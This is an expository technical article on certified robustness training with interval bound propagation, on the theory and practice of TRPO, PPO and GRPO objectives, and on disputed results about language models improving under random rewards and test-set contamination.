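The target is the same in every row, so the whole improvement in the bound comes from a smaller gap. But at s = 0 the hidden units don't depend on the input, so they can't help distinguish inputs. Training on the bound can also select a worse network. With s = 0 and a constant of −1 instead of −0.5, the true worst-case loss is 0.31, which is worse than in the first row, but the bound is also 0.31, which is much better than the first row's bound.

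### What training does to the weights

Shrinking weights makes the intervals narrower, and so does stopping terms from cancelling. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) works out when the latter makes IBP exact for two linear layers with weights W₁ and W₂. The smallest correct output intervals have radius |W₂W₁|ε, while IBP gives |W₂||W₁|ε. The paper calls the ratio of the first radius to the second the *tightness*, which is 1 when IBP is exact and near 0 when it is very loose.

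IBP is exact only if, for each input and output, the products of the weights along all the paths between them have the same sign. x − x fails this condition because its two paths have opposite signs. The condition severely restricts the network. Suppose no weight is zero, raising the first input raises both outputs, and raising the second input raises the first output. Then raising the second input must also raise the second output, so it can't count in favour of one class and against the other. With ten inputs and ten outputs, a designer could choose only 19 of the 100 signs freely.

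Random weights are far from this condition. For two linear layers with 500 hidden units between them, the expected tightness is about 0.056, and it falls exponentially with depth. Mao and colleagues trained a four-layer network on CIFAR-10 and measured its tightness and its accuracy on unaltered images. At ε = 2/255, adversarial training gave a tightness of 0.001 and an accuracy of 81.2%, while IBP training gave 0.803 and 63.0%. At ε = 8/255, adversarial training gave 0.007 and 69.3%, while IBP training gave 0.977 and 42.2%.

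Gowal and colleagues had already seen this effect when they compared IBP with a much slower, nearly exact solver on their IBP-trained networks. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, IBP left 68.44% of test images without a certificate, and the solver left 67.96%. At 2/255 the figures were 55.88% and 49.98%, so the network had adapted less to IBP's bound on the smaller region.

VAE decoders similarly develop posteriors that suit a restricted encoder, but in certified training a small gap is part of the goal, because a robust network that nobody can verify offers no guarantee. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) compares an adversarially trained network with a certified one on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 2/255. The adversarially trained network classified 88.67% of unaltered images correctly and 72.41% under a strong set of attacks,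 but a verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. The certified network scored 79.21% and 68.39%, and the verifier certified 65.08% of images, so its true worst-case accuracy lies between 65.08% and 68.39%. The adversarially trained network's worst-case accuracy is known only to be at most 72.41%, so it could be better than the certified network's or much worse.

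### The paradox of certified training

If loose intervals distort the network, a tighter bound should distort it less. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović et al., 2021) tested this with several *convex relaxations*, which enclose a network's possible outputs in a simpler shape. IBP is the loosest. hBox keeps exact linear relations between units except at ReLUs whose input can have either sign. DeepZ and CROWN enclose those ReLUs between sloping lines. CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the inner layers and CROWN for the output.

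The tightness score in the table is computed on one ordinarily trained network. It is the area under a curve showing how many images each method certifies as ε grows, which is a different measure from Mao and colleagues' ratio. The last two columns give certified accuracy after training with each bound, at ε = 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Bound used in training | Tightness score | Loss has jumps | Highly sensitive | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
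|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | no | no | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | yes | no | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | yes | yes | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | no | yes | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | yes | yes | 70.2% | out of memory |

hBox is provably tighter than IBP on every network. Jovanović and colleagues prove that the best network hBox can certify is therefore at least as good as the best one IBP can certify. Since training with hBox gave a worse result, the fault must lie in the search for good weights. IWAEs trained directly on L₆₄ had a similar problem.

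Jovanović and colleagues blame two properties of the loss. One is *discontinuity*. In their toy example, two hidden units both compute ReLU(x + w), for x in [−1, 1], and the output is their difference, which is always 0. For w between −1 and 1, hBox uses intervals for both units and gives the output a lower bound of −(1 + w), which falls toward −2 as w approaches 1. At w = 1 both units are certain to be active, so they cancel in hBox's calculation and the bound jumps to 0. Just below w = 1, the gradient does not reflect this jump and pushes w toward −1, where both units shut off.

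The other property is *sensitivity*, which measures how complicated the bound becomes as a function of the weights. If the first layer's weights shift by δ, the output bound is a ratio of polynomials in δ, and sensitivity is their highest possible degree. It is 1 for IBP and hBox, so their bounds are piecewise linear, but it grows exponentially with depth for DeepZ and CROWN. With two hidden layers and 100 units in every layer, the degree can reach 60,000, so there can be many poor local optima.

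The two properties explain IBP's win better than they explain the ranking of the other methods. DeepZ has one bad property and CROWN has both, yet they score almost the same on MNIST. hBox is second on MNIST but last on CIFAR-10. Jovanović and colleagues also modified the relaxations to remove one bad property at a time, but this often made another property worse, and none of the modified versions beat IBP.

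### Bounding less of the region, or smoothing the loss

The most successful response keeps the intervals but relies on them less. SABR, which Müller and colleagues introduced in 2023, first runs an attack to find a bad point, then applies IBP to a small box around it with radius λε. At λ = 1 this is ordinary IBP, and at λ = 0 it is adversarial training. MTL-IBP instead adds the two losses:

α × IBP loss + (1 − α) × adversarial loss

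Neither objective is an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a low value does not prove that the network is robust. A separate verifier does that after training, and it can split the problem into cases. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) explains that such verifiers use tighter relaxations than IBP because those relaxations don't have to be used for training.

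On Mao and colleagues' four-layer network at a perturbation radius of 2/255, SABR had lower tightness than IBP (0.182 versus 0.803) but higher ordinary accuracy (75.6% versus 63.0%) and higher certified accuracy (57.7% versus 51.3%). In a seven-layer network, reducing λ improved both accuracies until about λ = 0.4, where tightness fell below 0.5. IBP had therefore narrowed the gap more than certification required.

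*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) tests Jovanović and colleagues' explanation more directly by smoothing the loss. It replaces the loss at a given set of weights with the average loss over small random changes to those weights. Averaging turns jumps into slopes and makes local optima shallower, but too much averaging also flattens the good optima.

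On a small CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, training with ordinary gradients gave a certified accuracy of 37.69% with IBP and 36.72% with CROWN. With smoothing, IBP fell to 34.09% and CROWN rose to 38.95%. The smoothed runs started from an adversarially trained network, so they are not entirely comparable with the ordinary runs. But both smoothed runs had the same start, and CROWN, the tighter bound, gave clearly better results, which is good evidence that the shape of the loss causes much of the paradox. At 8/255, CROWN's advantage with smoothing nearly vanished (22.19% against 21.75% for IBP), and both results were below the 25.72% that IBP reached without smoothing.

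A version that needs less computation averages the gradients at two randomly changed sets of weights. With CROWN, on a wider five-layer network at 2/255, it reached 59.34% certified accuracy and 72.64% ordinary accuracy, compared with 56.36% and 70.60% for MTL-IBP. But CROWN was too computationally demanding to use on the seven-layer network that most papers report, so the best overall results still come from IBP-based methods.

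### Certified accuracy in 2026

Kaulen and colleagues retuned four older methods on that seven-layer network. For each method, the table shows whichever of the two settings they list had the higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. AD-CERT, Melis and colleagues' method, combines the IBP loss with training to imitate an adversarially trained network.

| Method | Ordinary, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Ordinary, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
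|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 69.18% | 55.99% | 50.98% | 35.35% |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.33% | 60.94% | 52.47% | 34.41% |
| SABR | 80.15% | 64.44% | 54.93% | 34.96% |
| MTL-IBP | 79.87% | 64.54% | 54.18% | 35.27% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% | 53.69% | 35.84% |

The version of CROWN-IBP compared here can shift from the tighter bound to plain intervals during training. It beats IBP by five points at a radius of 2/255 and loses by one at 8/255. The best settings kept more of the tighter bound at the smaller radius and almost none at the larger one. The paradox therefore depends on the size of the region, as the smoothing results also suggest.

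Progress has been much faster at the small radius. Gowal and colleagues' 2018 results correspond to certified accuracies of 50.0% at 2/255 and 32.0% at 8/255, so eight years of work have added about 15 points at 2/255 and 4 points at 8/255. SortNet, whose architecture limits how fast the output can change with the input, reaches 40.39% at 8/255, which is better than every method in the table.

Differences of about half a point mean little, because results vary that much between random seeds. The figures are also somewhat too high, because Kaulen and colleagues followed the field's usual practice of choosing settings on the test images. When they used separate images instead, every method did worse at 2/255.

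Looser training objectives also leave more work for the verifier. Checking Kaulen and colleagues' selected MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 took 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. A limit of 100 seconds cut this to 208 hours without changing which settings were best. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) uses six networks trained with MTL-IBP as a hard test for verifiers, including cases that a leading verifier could not settle in the time allowed. It describes exact verification as a major bottleneck, since better training has little practical value if proving the result takes too much computation.

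## From a bound on return to a clipped objective: TRPO and PPO

The IBP bound is loose when training starts, so a network can improve it just by closing the gap to the target. The bound behind TRPO and PPO equals the target at the current policy, so any step that raises the bound must also raise the target, as in EM. But the provable bound allows only very small steps, and the objectives people use instead don't have its guarantee.

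### Why data from an old policy give only a local surrogate

An agent in some *state*, such as the positions of a robot's joints, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. The target is the *return*, the expected sum of all rewards. Designers often multiply the reward at step t by γᵗ, where the *discount* γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its value.

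A new policy's return equals the old policy's return plus the expected discounted sum, along the new policy's path, of each action's advantage A over the old policy's average. This identity is exact, but it involves the states that the new policy would visit, and the data contain only states that the old policy visited. Training can correct for the change in actions with importance weights, here the probability ratio

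r = new policy's probability of the action / old policy's probability of it

but it leaves the mix of states as it was. The result is

surrogate = old return + average over old data of the sum of γᵗ r A

*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) explains that this surrogate has the same value and slope as the return at the old policy. A small enough step that raises the surrogate therefore also raises the return, but matching value and slope don't determine how small the step must be. The surrogate's error comes from paths on which the new policy acts differently from the old one more than once.

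For example, suppose a delivery robot passes two shortcuts. Taking one earns a reward of 1, taking neither earns 0, and taking both drains the battery and earns −10. The old policy takes each shortcut with probability 0.01, and a new policy takes each with probability p. Without discounting, the return is 2p − 12p², and the surrogate is its tangent at p = 0.01.

| Probability of taking each shortcut | Surrogate | Return |
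|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (old policy) | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| 0.05 | 0.089 | 0.070 |
| 0.2 | 0.353 | −0.080 |
| 0.5 | 0.881 | −2.000 |

The old policy almost never takes both shortcuts, so that outcome has very little weight in its data. The return peaks at p = 0.083, but the surrogate keeps rising past that point.

### The TRPO bound and its constant

Schulman and colleagues turned the surrogate into a lower bound by subtracting a penalty:

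return ≥ surrogate − C × (largest KL divergence between the old and new policies in any state)

C = 4γ × (largest absolute advantage) / (1 − γ)²

The KL divergence is zero at the old policy, so the bound equals the return there. An algorithm that repeatedly maximizes the bound and then collects new data therefore belongs to the family of methods that Wu and Lange describe.

With a discount of 0.99 and a largest advantage of 1, C = 4 × 0.99 / 0.0001 = 39,600. Let v be the largest share of probability that an update moves between actions in any state (the *total variation distance*). The surrogate can rise by at most 200v, because the discount weights sum to 100 and each step can gain at most 2v before discounting. By Pinsker's inequality, the KL divergence is at least 2v², so the penalty is at least 79,200v². The gain can exceed the penalty only if v is below about 0.0025, so the bound can't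 guarantee improvement for an update that moves more than about a quarter of a percent of the probability in some state.

Schulman and colleagues also found the steps far too small, so their practical algorithm, *trust region policy optimization* (TRPO), departs from the proof in several ways.

| In the proof | In TRPO |
|---|---|
| A KL penalty with weight C | A fixed limit on the KL divergence, 0.01 in the robot experiments |
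| The largest KL divergence over all states | The average over sampled states |
| Exact advantages | Estimates from samples |
| The exact maximum of the bound | An approximate solution, followed by a search along that direction |

If the largest KL divergence were 0.01, the penalty with C = 39,600 would be 396, while the surrogate could rise by at most about 14, so the bound would not guarantee any improvement. TRPO nevertheless learned to make simulated robots swim, hop and walk. A version with a fixed penalty on KL divergence instead of a fixed limit never learned to hop or walk forward. The largest KL divergence was practical to compute only for the task of balancing a pole on a cart, where limiting it led to slightly slower learning than limiting the average.

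*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later justified the average with a new bound. That bound caps how far the return can fall in a step within the KL limit, but does not guarantee that it rises. Recent methods for language models, including *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), still start from the 2015 bound. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) also replaces the worst case with a batch average to make the problem tractable.

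### PPO's clipped objective

TRPO needs second-order information about the KL divergence, which makes it complicated and expensive for large networks. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, replaced the KL limit with an objective that ordinary gradient steps can optimize. *Proximal policy optimization* (PPO) collects a batch of data, makes several passes over it, and then discards it. For each action in the batch, the objective is

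min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) moves r to the nearest end of the range if it lies outside. With ε = 0.2, the range runs from 0.8 to 1.2. Four cases show what happens outside it.

| Ratio | Advantage | r × A | Clipped version | Objective | Gradient with respect to the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | +1 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | +1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | +1 |
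| 1.5 | −1 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | −1 |
| 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |

The gradient is zero where the policy has already made a good action at least 20% more likely, or a bad action at least 20% less likely. Where the policy has moved the wrong way, the full gradient remains and pushes the ratio back. Without the minimum, clipping would make all four gradients zero, and training could not undo a mistake once the ratio had left the range.

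The objective takes a minimum, so it never exceeds r × A. This makes it a lower bound on the unclipped surrogate, but not on the return. The PPO paper's introduction calls it a lower bound on the policy's performance, but the derivation supports only the bound on the surrogate. In the shortcut example, the clipped objective (with the old return added) is about −0.03 at p = 0.5, far above the true return of −2. It peaks at p = 0.012, where the probability of taking a shortcut has risen by 20%. An optimizer that found this peak would make a safe but very small improvement.

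A different argument does guarantee that PPO's updates never lower the return, but only under ideal conditions. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) points out that the clipped objective fits the general theory in *Mirror Learning* (2022), which provides this guarantee. Suppose an optimizer knows the exact advantages and maximizes the clipped objective separately in every state. The old policy scores zero in each state, so the new one scores at least zero. Its unclipped score, which is its expected advantage, is at least as high, so by the exact identity its return can't be lower than the old policy's. Real networks share parameters between states, so an update can raise the score in some states and lower it in others.

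### Clipping removes an incentive but doesn't confine the ratio

A zero gradient stops an example from pushing its own ratio further out, but it doesn't pull the ratio back. Other examples in the batch change the same parameters and can still push it outward. In *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wang, He and colleagues (2019) prove that the ratio moves further out after any small enough step whose overall direction agrees with the direction in which the clipped example was already moving. In a million samples from benchmark tasks, they found this agreement in 25% to 45%, depending on the task.

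In their experiments on simulated robots, the largest ratios exceeded 4 on every task, although the upper limit was 1.2. On three of the tasks, more than 30% of the ratios were out of range. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) gives another reason ratios can leave the range. Every ratio equals 1 at the start of a batch, so clipping has no effect on the first gradient step, however large it is.

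Keeping the sampled action's ratio in range would not limit the KL divergence either. Suppose a policy chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the data contain only the first action. An update to 0.5, 0.5 and 0 leaves that action's ratio at 1, but the KL divergence from the old policy to the new one is infinite. Wang and colleagues prove that the same problem exists for Gaussian policies over continuous actions.

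Engstrom and colleagues found that the average KL divergence usually stayed small anyway. On Humanoid, a task with a simulated human body, PPO and TRPO both broke the ratio limit but kept the average KL divergence within a reasonable range. When the researchers removed PPO's implementation details but kept the same clipped objective, the KL divergence changed differently during training, so the objective alone doesn't determine how far the policy moves.

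These details include scaling the rewards, starting from particular initial weights and lowering the learning rate over time. Engstrom and colleagues trained at least 80 agents for each average reward in the table.

| Method | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the details | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without the details | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
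| TRPO without the details | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO with details but no clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

Adding the details made more difference than switching between PPO and TRPO. PPO with the details but no clipping also scored higher than PPO with clipping alone on all three tasks, though the difference on Walker2d was within the margin of error.

Other results seem to contradict this. In the original PPO experiments on seven robot tasks, the average normalized score was 0.82 with ε = 0.2 and −0.39 without clipping, where 0 is the score of a random policy. Wang and colleagues also found that training failed on every task when they removed clipping or raised ε to 0.6. The learning rates probably explain the difference. Schulman and colleagues kept the other settings fixed when they removed clipping, whereas Engstrom and colleagues tuned the unclipped version separately and ended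 up with policy learning rates four to eight times lower than for standard PPO. Training still has to keep the policy close to the one that collected the data, but it can apparently do so mostly by taking small steps.

Wang and colleagues' method, Truly PPO, applies a KL penalty once the KL divergence in a state passes a threshold. It earned about 25% more reward than PPO on Walker2d and 15% more on Hopper, but slightly less on a swimming task. Wang and colleagues prove that the method never lowers the return if the penalty has TRPO's weight C and uses the largest KL divergence over all states. Their experiments used a weight of 5 and the KL divergence in each sampled state, so this guarantee doesn't cover the version they tested either.

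### Whether the surrogate tracks the return

In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) tested directly whether a higher surrogate means a higher return, which none of the measurements above show. They moved a policy's parameters along the direction of its next update and along a random direction. At each point they computed the surrogate and estimated the true reward from a million state-action pairs.

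Early in training on Humanoid, the surrogate and the true reward agreed fairly well. Later in training, with the roughly 2,000 state-action pairs per update that standard implementations use, steps that raised the surrogate often lowered the true reward. With several orders of magnitude more data, TRPO's surrogate matched the true reward much better, but PPO's steps still consistently lowered the true reward.

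Noise explains most of TRPO's problem but not PPO's. The surrogate and the return should have the same slope at the old policy if the advantages are exact, but here they were estimated, and on Walker2d the network that predicted future reward was off by about 50%. TRPO relied on similar estimates, though, so the more likely cause of PPO's problem is that its repeated passes over one batch carry the policy beyond the region where the surrogate is accurate.

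These local results don't explain why the agents still improved over training as a whole. Ilyas and colleagues also found that typical gradient estimates were only weakly correlated with the true gradient, and sometimes uncorrelated or negatively correlated. Apparently many poor steps can add up to progress if each is small and new data arrive often.

### GRPO and a bound for language models

PPO normally trains a second network to predict future reward, which is expensive and often inaccurate for language models. *Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, compares answers to the same prompt instead. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, give the usual form. The old policy writes G answers to a prompt, and a checker gives each a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The advantage of an answer is

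A = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / (the group's standard deviation)

If two of eight answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight have the same reward, the group gives no information about which to favour. Every token in an answer has the same advantage, and GRPO applies PPO's clipping to each token's ratio separately.

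TRPO's bound doesn't carry over directly, because training on language models usually has no discount and C is infinite at γ = 1. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derived a version for answers of at most T tokens. If no reward exceeds 1 in size, then

change in expected reward ≥ change in surrogate − 2T(T − 1)v²

where v is again the largest total variation distance in any state. For 1,000 tokens, the constant is almost 2 million. The surrogate can rise by at most 2Tv, so the bound can certify an improvement only if v is below 1/(T − 1), or about 0.001.

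Their second bound, which they describe as tighter for long answers, replaces the penalty with four times the expected sum of the distances over all tokens. But the surrogate can rise by at most twice that sum, so the right-hand side is never positive. The bound therefore limits how much an update can hurt but can't guarantee that an update helps.

Qi and colleagues also explain why the probability ratio is a poor measure of the distance between the old and new policies when the vocabulary is large. Raising a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 gives a ratio of 100, far outside PPO's clipping range, but moves less than 1% of the total probability. A drop from 0.99 to 0.80 moves 19%, yet its ratio of 0.81 is still within the range. The total variation distance is half the average of |r − 1| over tokens sampled from the old policy, so PPO in effect estimates it from a single sample. Their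 method, DPPO, keeps PPO's rule about which direction of update to block but tests the change in the token's probability instead of the ratio.

A stability test used a small model and 1,460 mathematics problems that the model could already sometimes solve, so a stable training method should approach 100% accuracy. Methods that didn't limit the update collapsed, while DPPO came close to a perfect score. Training was difficult partly because the software that generated answers and the software that trained the model computed slightly different probabilities from the same parameters. Limiting the update worked when the limit was relative to the probabilities that had generated the data, but not when it was relative to the training software's probabilities.

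They then stabilized an unstable method with a single restriction, which stopped it from lowering the probability of a token from a below-average answer by 0.5 or more. The restriction affected at most 0.5% of updates. This is good evidence that some limit is necessary, but not that limiting the ratio is wrong, because a fall of 0.5 always brings the ratio to 0.5 or less and PPO would block it too. Comparisons with GRPO are better evidence against limiting the ratio. Loosening GRPO's clipping for tokens with probabilities below 0.1 made it learn faster, and DPPO learned faster and scored higher than GRPO in five larger experiments.

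Clipping also biases the surrogate, and Chen and colleagues bound the expected size of the bias caused by the upper clipping limit. For small learning rates, this bias shrinks at least in proportion to the learning rate, but it can grow with the length of the answer. The theorem compares the clipped and unclipped surrogates, so it doesn't bound the gap between either one and the expected reward. The same paper also links clipping to lower *policy entropy*, a measure of how spread out the model's choices are.

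### Coverage collapse and reference resets

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that training can go badly wrong even if it avoids the gap entirely and follows the exact gradient of the expected reward. They study plain REINFORCE and measure a model's *coverage* by the average number of answers it must generate to produce a best one, so lower numbers are better.

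They construct a problem with one prompt and a starting model that needs at most six attempts on average to find the best answer. Under exact gradient steps, the expected reward rises at every step, but the probability of the best answer falls until finding it takes exponentially many attempts. The gradient toward the best answer then almost vanishes, and training needs exponentially many steps to recover. Sampling 20 answers from the starting model would have found the best answer with probability at least 97%.

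A smaller example shows how this can happen. Suppose the best answer has reward 1 and probability 1/6, and a slightly worse one has reward 0.9 and probability 1/2. The remaining probability is spread thinly over many answers with reward 0. If each answer has its own parameter, the gradient for that parameter is the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. The second-best answer starts with a larger gradient because it is more common, and its probability grows at the expense of all the others. By the time the expected reward has risen from 0.62 to about 0.885, the probability of the best answer has fallen from 17% to about 2.5%.

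Huang and colleagues prove that in their problem, a penalty on the KL divergence from the starting model, which many training recipes add, doesn't prevent this at any weight. The penalty has to be weak for the model to come close to the best possible reward, and a weak penalty pulls the model back strongly only after coverage has collapsed.

Their remedy is a *reference reset*. Training strongly penalizes distance from a recent policy, makes a limited improvement, and then takes the improved policy as the new reference. The policy stays close to the reference within each stage but can move far from the starting model over many stages. This resembles the original TRPO procedure, which also penalizes distance from the latest policy.

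For versions of PPO and GRPO with such resets, Huang and colleagues prove that the numbers of samples and gradient steps needed depend on the starting model's coverage instead of the much worse coverage that can develop during training. The proof covers models that learn a single layer on top of fixed features, not full language models. In this theory, the KL penalty alone is enough for efficient learning, and clipping reduces the number of samples needed to handle large importance weights but doesn't directly improve the optimization.

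## Clipping in language models: learning from random rewards

Clipping limits GRPO's updates, but it can also push the model in a direction unrelated to the rewards. Random rewards are a good way to detect this. If a coin flip gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0, every policy has an expected reward of 0.5, so the target is flat. Any consistent drift in the model must then come from the surrogate, as it did for the invertible encoders whose mutual information stayed constant.

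### Gains from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open mathematics model from Alibaba, with several kinds of reward. They tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, on which its accuracy was 49.4% before training.

| What earned a reward | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 |
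| The most common of 64 answers from the untrained model | +27.1 |
| A specific wrong answer | +24.1 |
| A coin flip | +21.4 |
| Any answer inside a box | +13.8 |

Rewarding answers at random with probability 0.7, 0.3 or even 0.001 also eventually raised accuracy by 15 to 20 points. At 0.001, only about one in 63 groups of 16 answers contains any reward. A probability of 0 changed nothing, because identical rewards make every advantage zero.

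Llama and OLMo models, from Meta and the Allen Institute for AI, gained little from random rewards or got worse. Shao and colleagues attribute the difference to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's frequent use of Python code in its answers. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code, although no software ran the code and the model had to predict the output. These answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without code. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to over 90%.

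The habit of using code helps Qwen2.5-Math even without training, but it hurts some other models. Forcing Qwen2.5-Math to begin with a sentence about using Python raised its accuracy by 15 points, while the same sentence lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. Under true rewards, unlike random ones, Qwen2.5-Math's code use first rose and then fell as the model got better at reasoning in words, which suggests that it was learning more than a habit it already had.

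### How clipping can turn noise into a direction

Without clipping, random rewards have no average effect on the gradient. The rewards are independent of the answers, so the expected update is the average advantage times the average gradient of the probability ratio. This product is zero because the advantages in a group add up to zero. Individual updates are rarely zero, though, because some answers get higher rewards than others by chance.

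With clipping, positive and negative advantages no longer cancel once a ratio leaves the clipping range. Suppose the range is 0.8 to 1.2 and advantages of +1 and −1 are equally likely. The clipped objective then averages 0 inside the range and −0.15 at a ratio of 0.5 or 1.5. The expected gradient therefore pushes ratios outside the range back into it. The unclipped surrogate averages 0 at every ratio, so the whole expected step goes toward closing the gap between the two objectives.

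Clipping pushes the model back toward the old policy, but it does so unevenly because probabilities can't exceed 1. In Shao and colleagues' example, a token with probability 0.85 would have to reach 1.02 to hit the upper limit, so clipping never undoes an accidental rise. A token with probability 0.02 hits the limit at 0.024. Each new batch starts from the latest policy, so uncorrected rises in likely tokens can accumulate, and the model drifts toward what it already does most often.

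Clipping also undoes accidental falls in a token's probability, which protects rare tokens to some extent. But the upper limit is closer, since a token's log-probability has to rise by only 0.18 to reach it, compared with a fall of 0.22 to reach the lower limit.

To test this explanation, Shao and colleagues disabled clipping in three ways. They could delete it from the loss, use the whole batch for a single update, or shrink the batch to the size of one update. With only one update per batch, every ratio equalled 1, so clipping never took effect. In the standard runs, the average probability of the sampled tokens rose along with code use and accuracy. Without clipping, this probability stayed roughly constant and accuracy did not reliably improve.

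These comparisons are weaker than they look. The runs with one update per batch made an eighth as many updates, so they had less chance to change. Removing clipping from the loss gives a fairer comparison, but those results varied enormously between random seeds, and some runs reached high accuracy. In June 2025, Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work. Their February 2026 revision gives clipping bias as the explanation, a stronger claim than those first experiments support.

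### Replications that disagree

Chen and colleagues, in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the experiment with nearly the same settings and found almost the reverse. Accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. They say the only difference was that their prompt asked for the final answer in a box. But Shao and colleagues report using Qwen's default prompt, which makes the same request, so it is unclear why the results conflict.

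Chen and colleagues also argue that clipping happens too rarely to provide a meaningful learning signal. In their runs, it affected at most 0.2% of tokens and about 0.1% on average. They calculate that, with these settings, the unclipped surrogate is at least 17 times as large as the correction from upper clipping.

The calculation doesn't establish that clipping is too small to explain the gains, because it compares average sizes and ignores signs. Under random rewards, the unclipped term is large but points in a different direction each time, so its sum grows only with the square root of the number of updates. The sum of a consistent term grows in proportion to the number of updates. A correction one seventeenth as large that always pointed the same way would therefore match the unclipped term after about 300 updates. The real correction is surely less consistent than that, and the factor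 of 17 is only a minimum, so this doesn't show that clipping causes the gains. The runs that improved without clipping are better evidence against the clipping explanation.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues compared algorithms instead of switching clipping on and off. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with RLOO and REBEL, two methods that don't clip. RLOO uses an unbiased estimate of the gradient of expected reward, and REBEL approximates a natural-gradient step. Random rewards left performance flat under both methods. PPO and GRPO, which do clip, changed it considerably. GRPO improved the model with one random seed and made it worse with another.

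A further experiment used no language, only a choice between two actions with equal expected reward. GRPO drifted toward whichever action was more likely at the start, and plain REINFORCE did not. This is good evidence for a bias toward likely choices, and it doesn't depend on a benchmark or a prompt.

| | Shao and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Oertell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training problems | DeepScaleR | DeepScaleR | MATH |
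| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Random rewards with clipping | Consistent gains | Some runs gain, others decline | Up or down, depending on the seed |
| Random rewards without clipping | No reliable gain, but some runs do well | Often gains | Flat, with other algorithms |

According to Chen and colleagues, Oertell and colleagues also used a smaller batch and limited answers to 1,024 tokens. The limit in the original experiments was 4,096 tokens, which Chen and colleagues matched more closely. A learning rate one fifth as high makes a random walk much shorter, which could explain part of the flat result.

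A random walk could also raise accuracy if the model starts with unusually low accuracy, as Qwen2.5-Math-7B did. When Shao and colleagues replaced the default prompt with a paragraph of meaningless placeholder Latin, accuracy rose from 49.4% to 68.8% without training, nearly as much as it rose with random rewards. Many small changes to the model might have a similar effect, whether clipping or chance produces them. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat better prompting, which requires no training.

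Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards help models that are already strong on the training problems. A Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers gained about as much as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while the weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not. On harder training problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy fluctuated without improving much.

Their explanation is based on how much advantage correct answers lose when rewards are random instead of true. If n of G answers are correct, they lose a total of n(G − n)/G on average. With 16 answers, this is 3 whether 12 or 4 are correct. Under random rewards, the correct answers' average advantage is zero in both cases. The formula may help explain why accuracy fluctuates most when about half of the answers are correct, but it doesn't explain why strong models improve.

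### Test problems in the training data

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improves because it has memorized much of the test. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and checked whether the models could reproduce the rest word for word.

| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500: rest of the problem reproduced | 54.6% | 3.8% |
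| MATH-500: correct answer from the partial problem | 53.6% | 2.4% |
| LiveMathBench (2025): rest of the problem reproduced | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench (2025): correct answer from the partial problem | 2.0% | 1.0% |

The results on MATH-500 are hard to explain unless the problems were in Qwen's training data. On LiveMathBench, whose problems appeared later, the two models have similar results.

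Wu and colleagues randomly generated new arithmetic problems and trained the model on them. Correct rewards steadily improved accuracy. Random rewards made training unstable and did not reliably improve accuracy, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model. They conclude that the gains on MATH-500 come from contamination, not from Qwen's greater mathematical ability.

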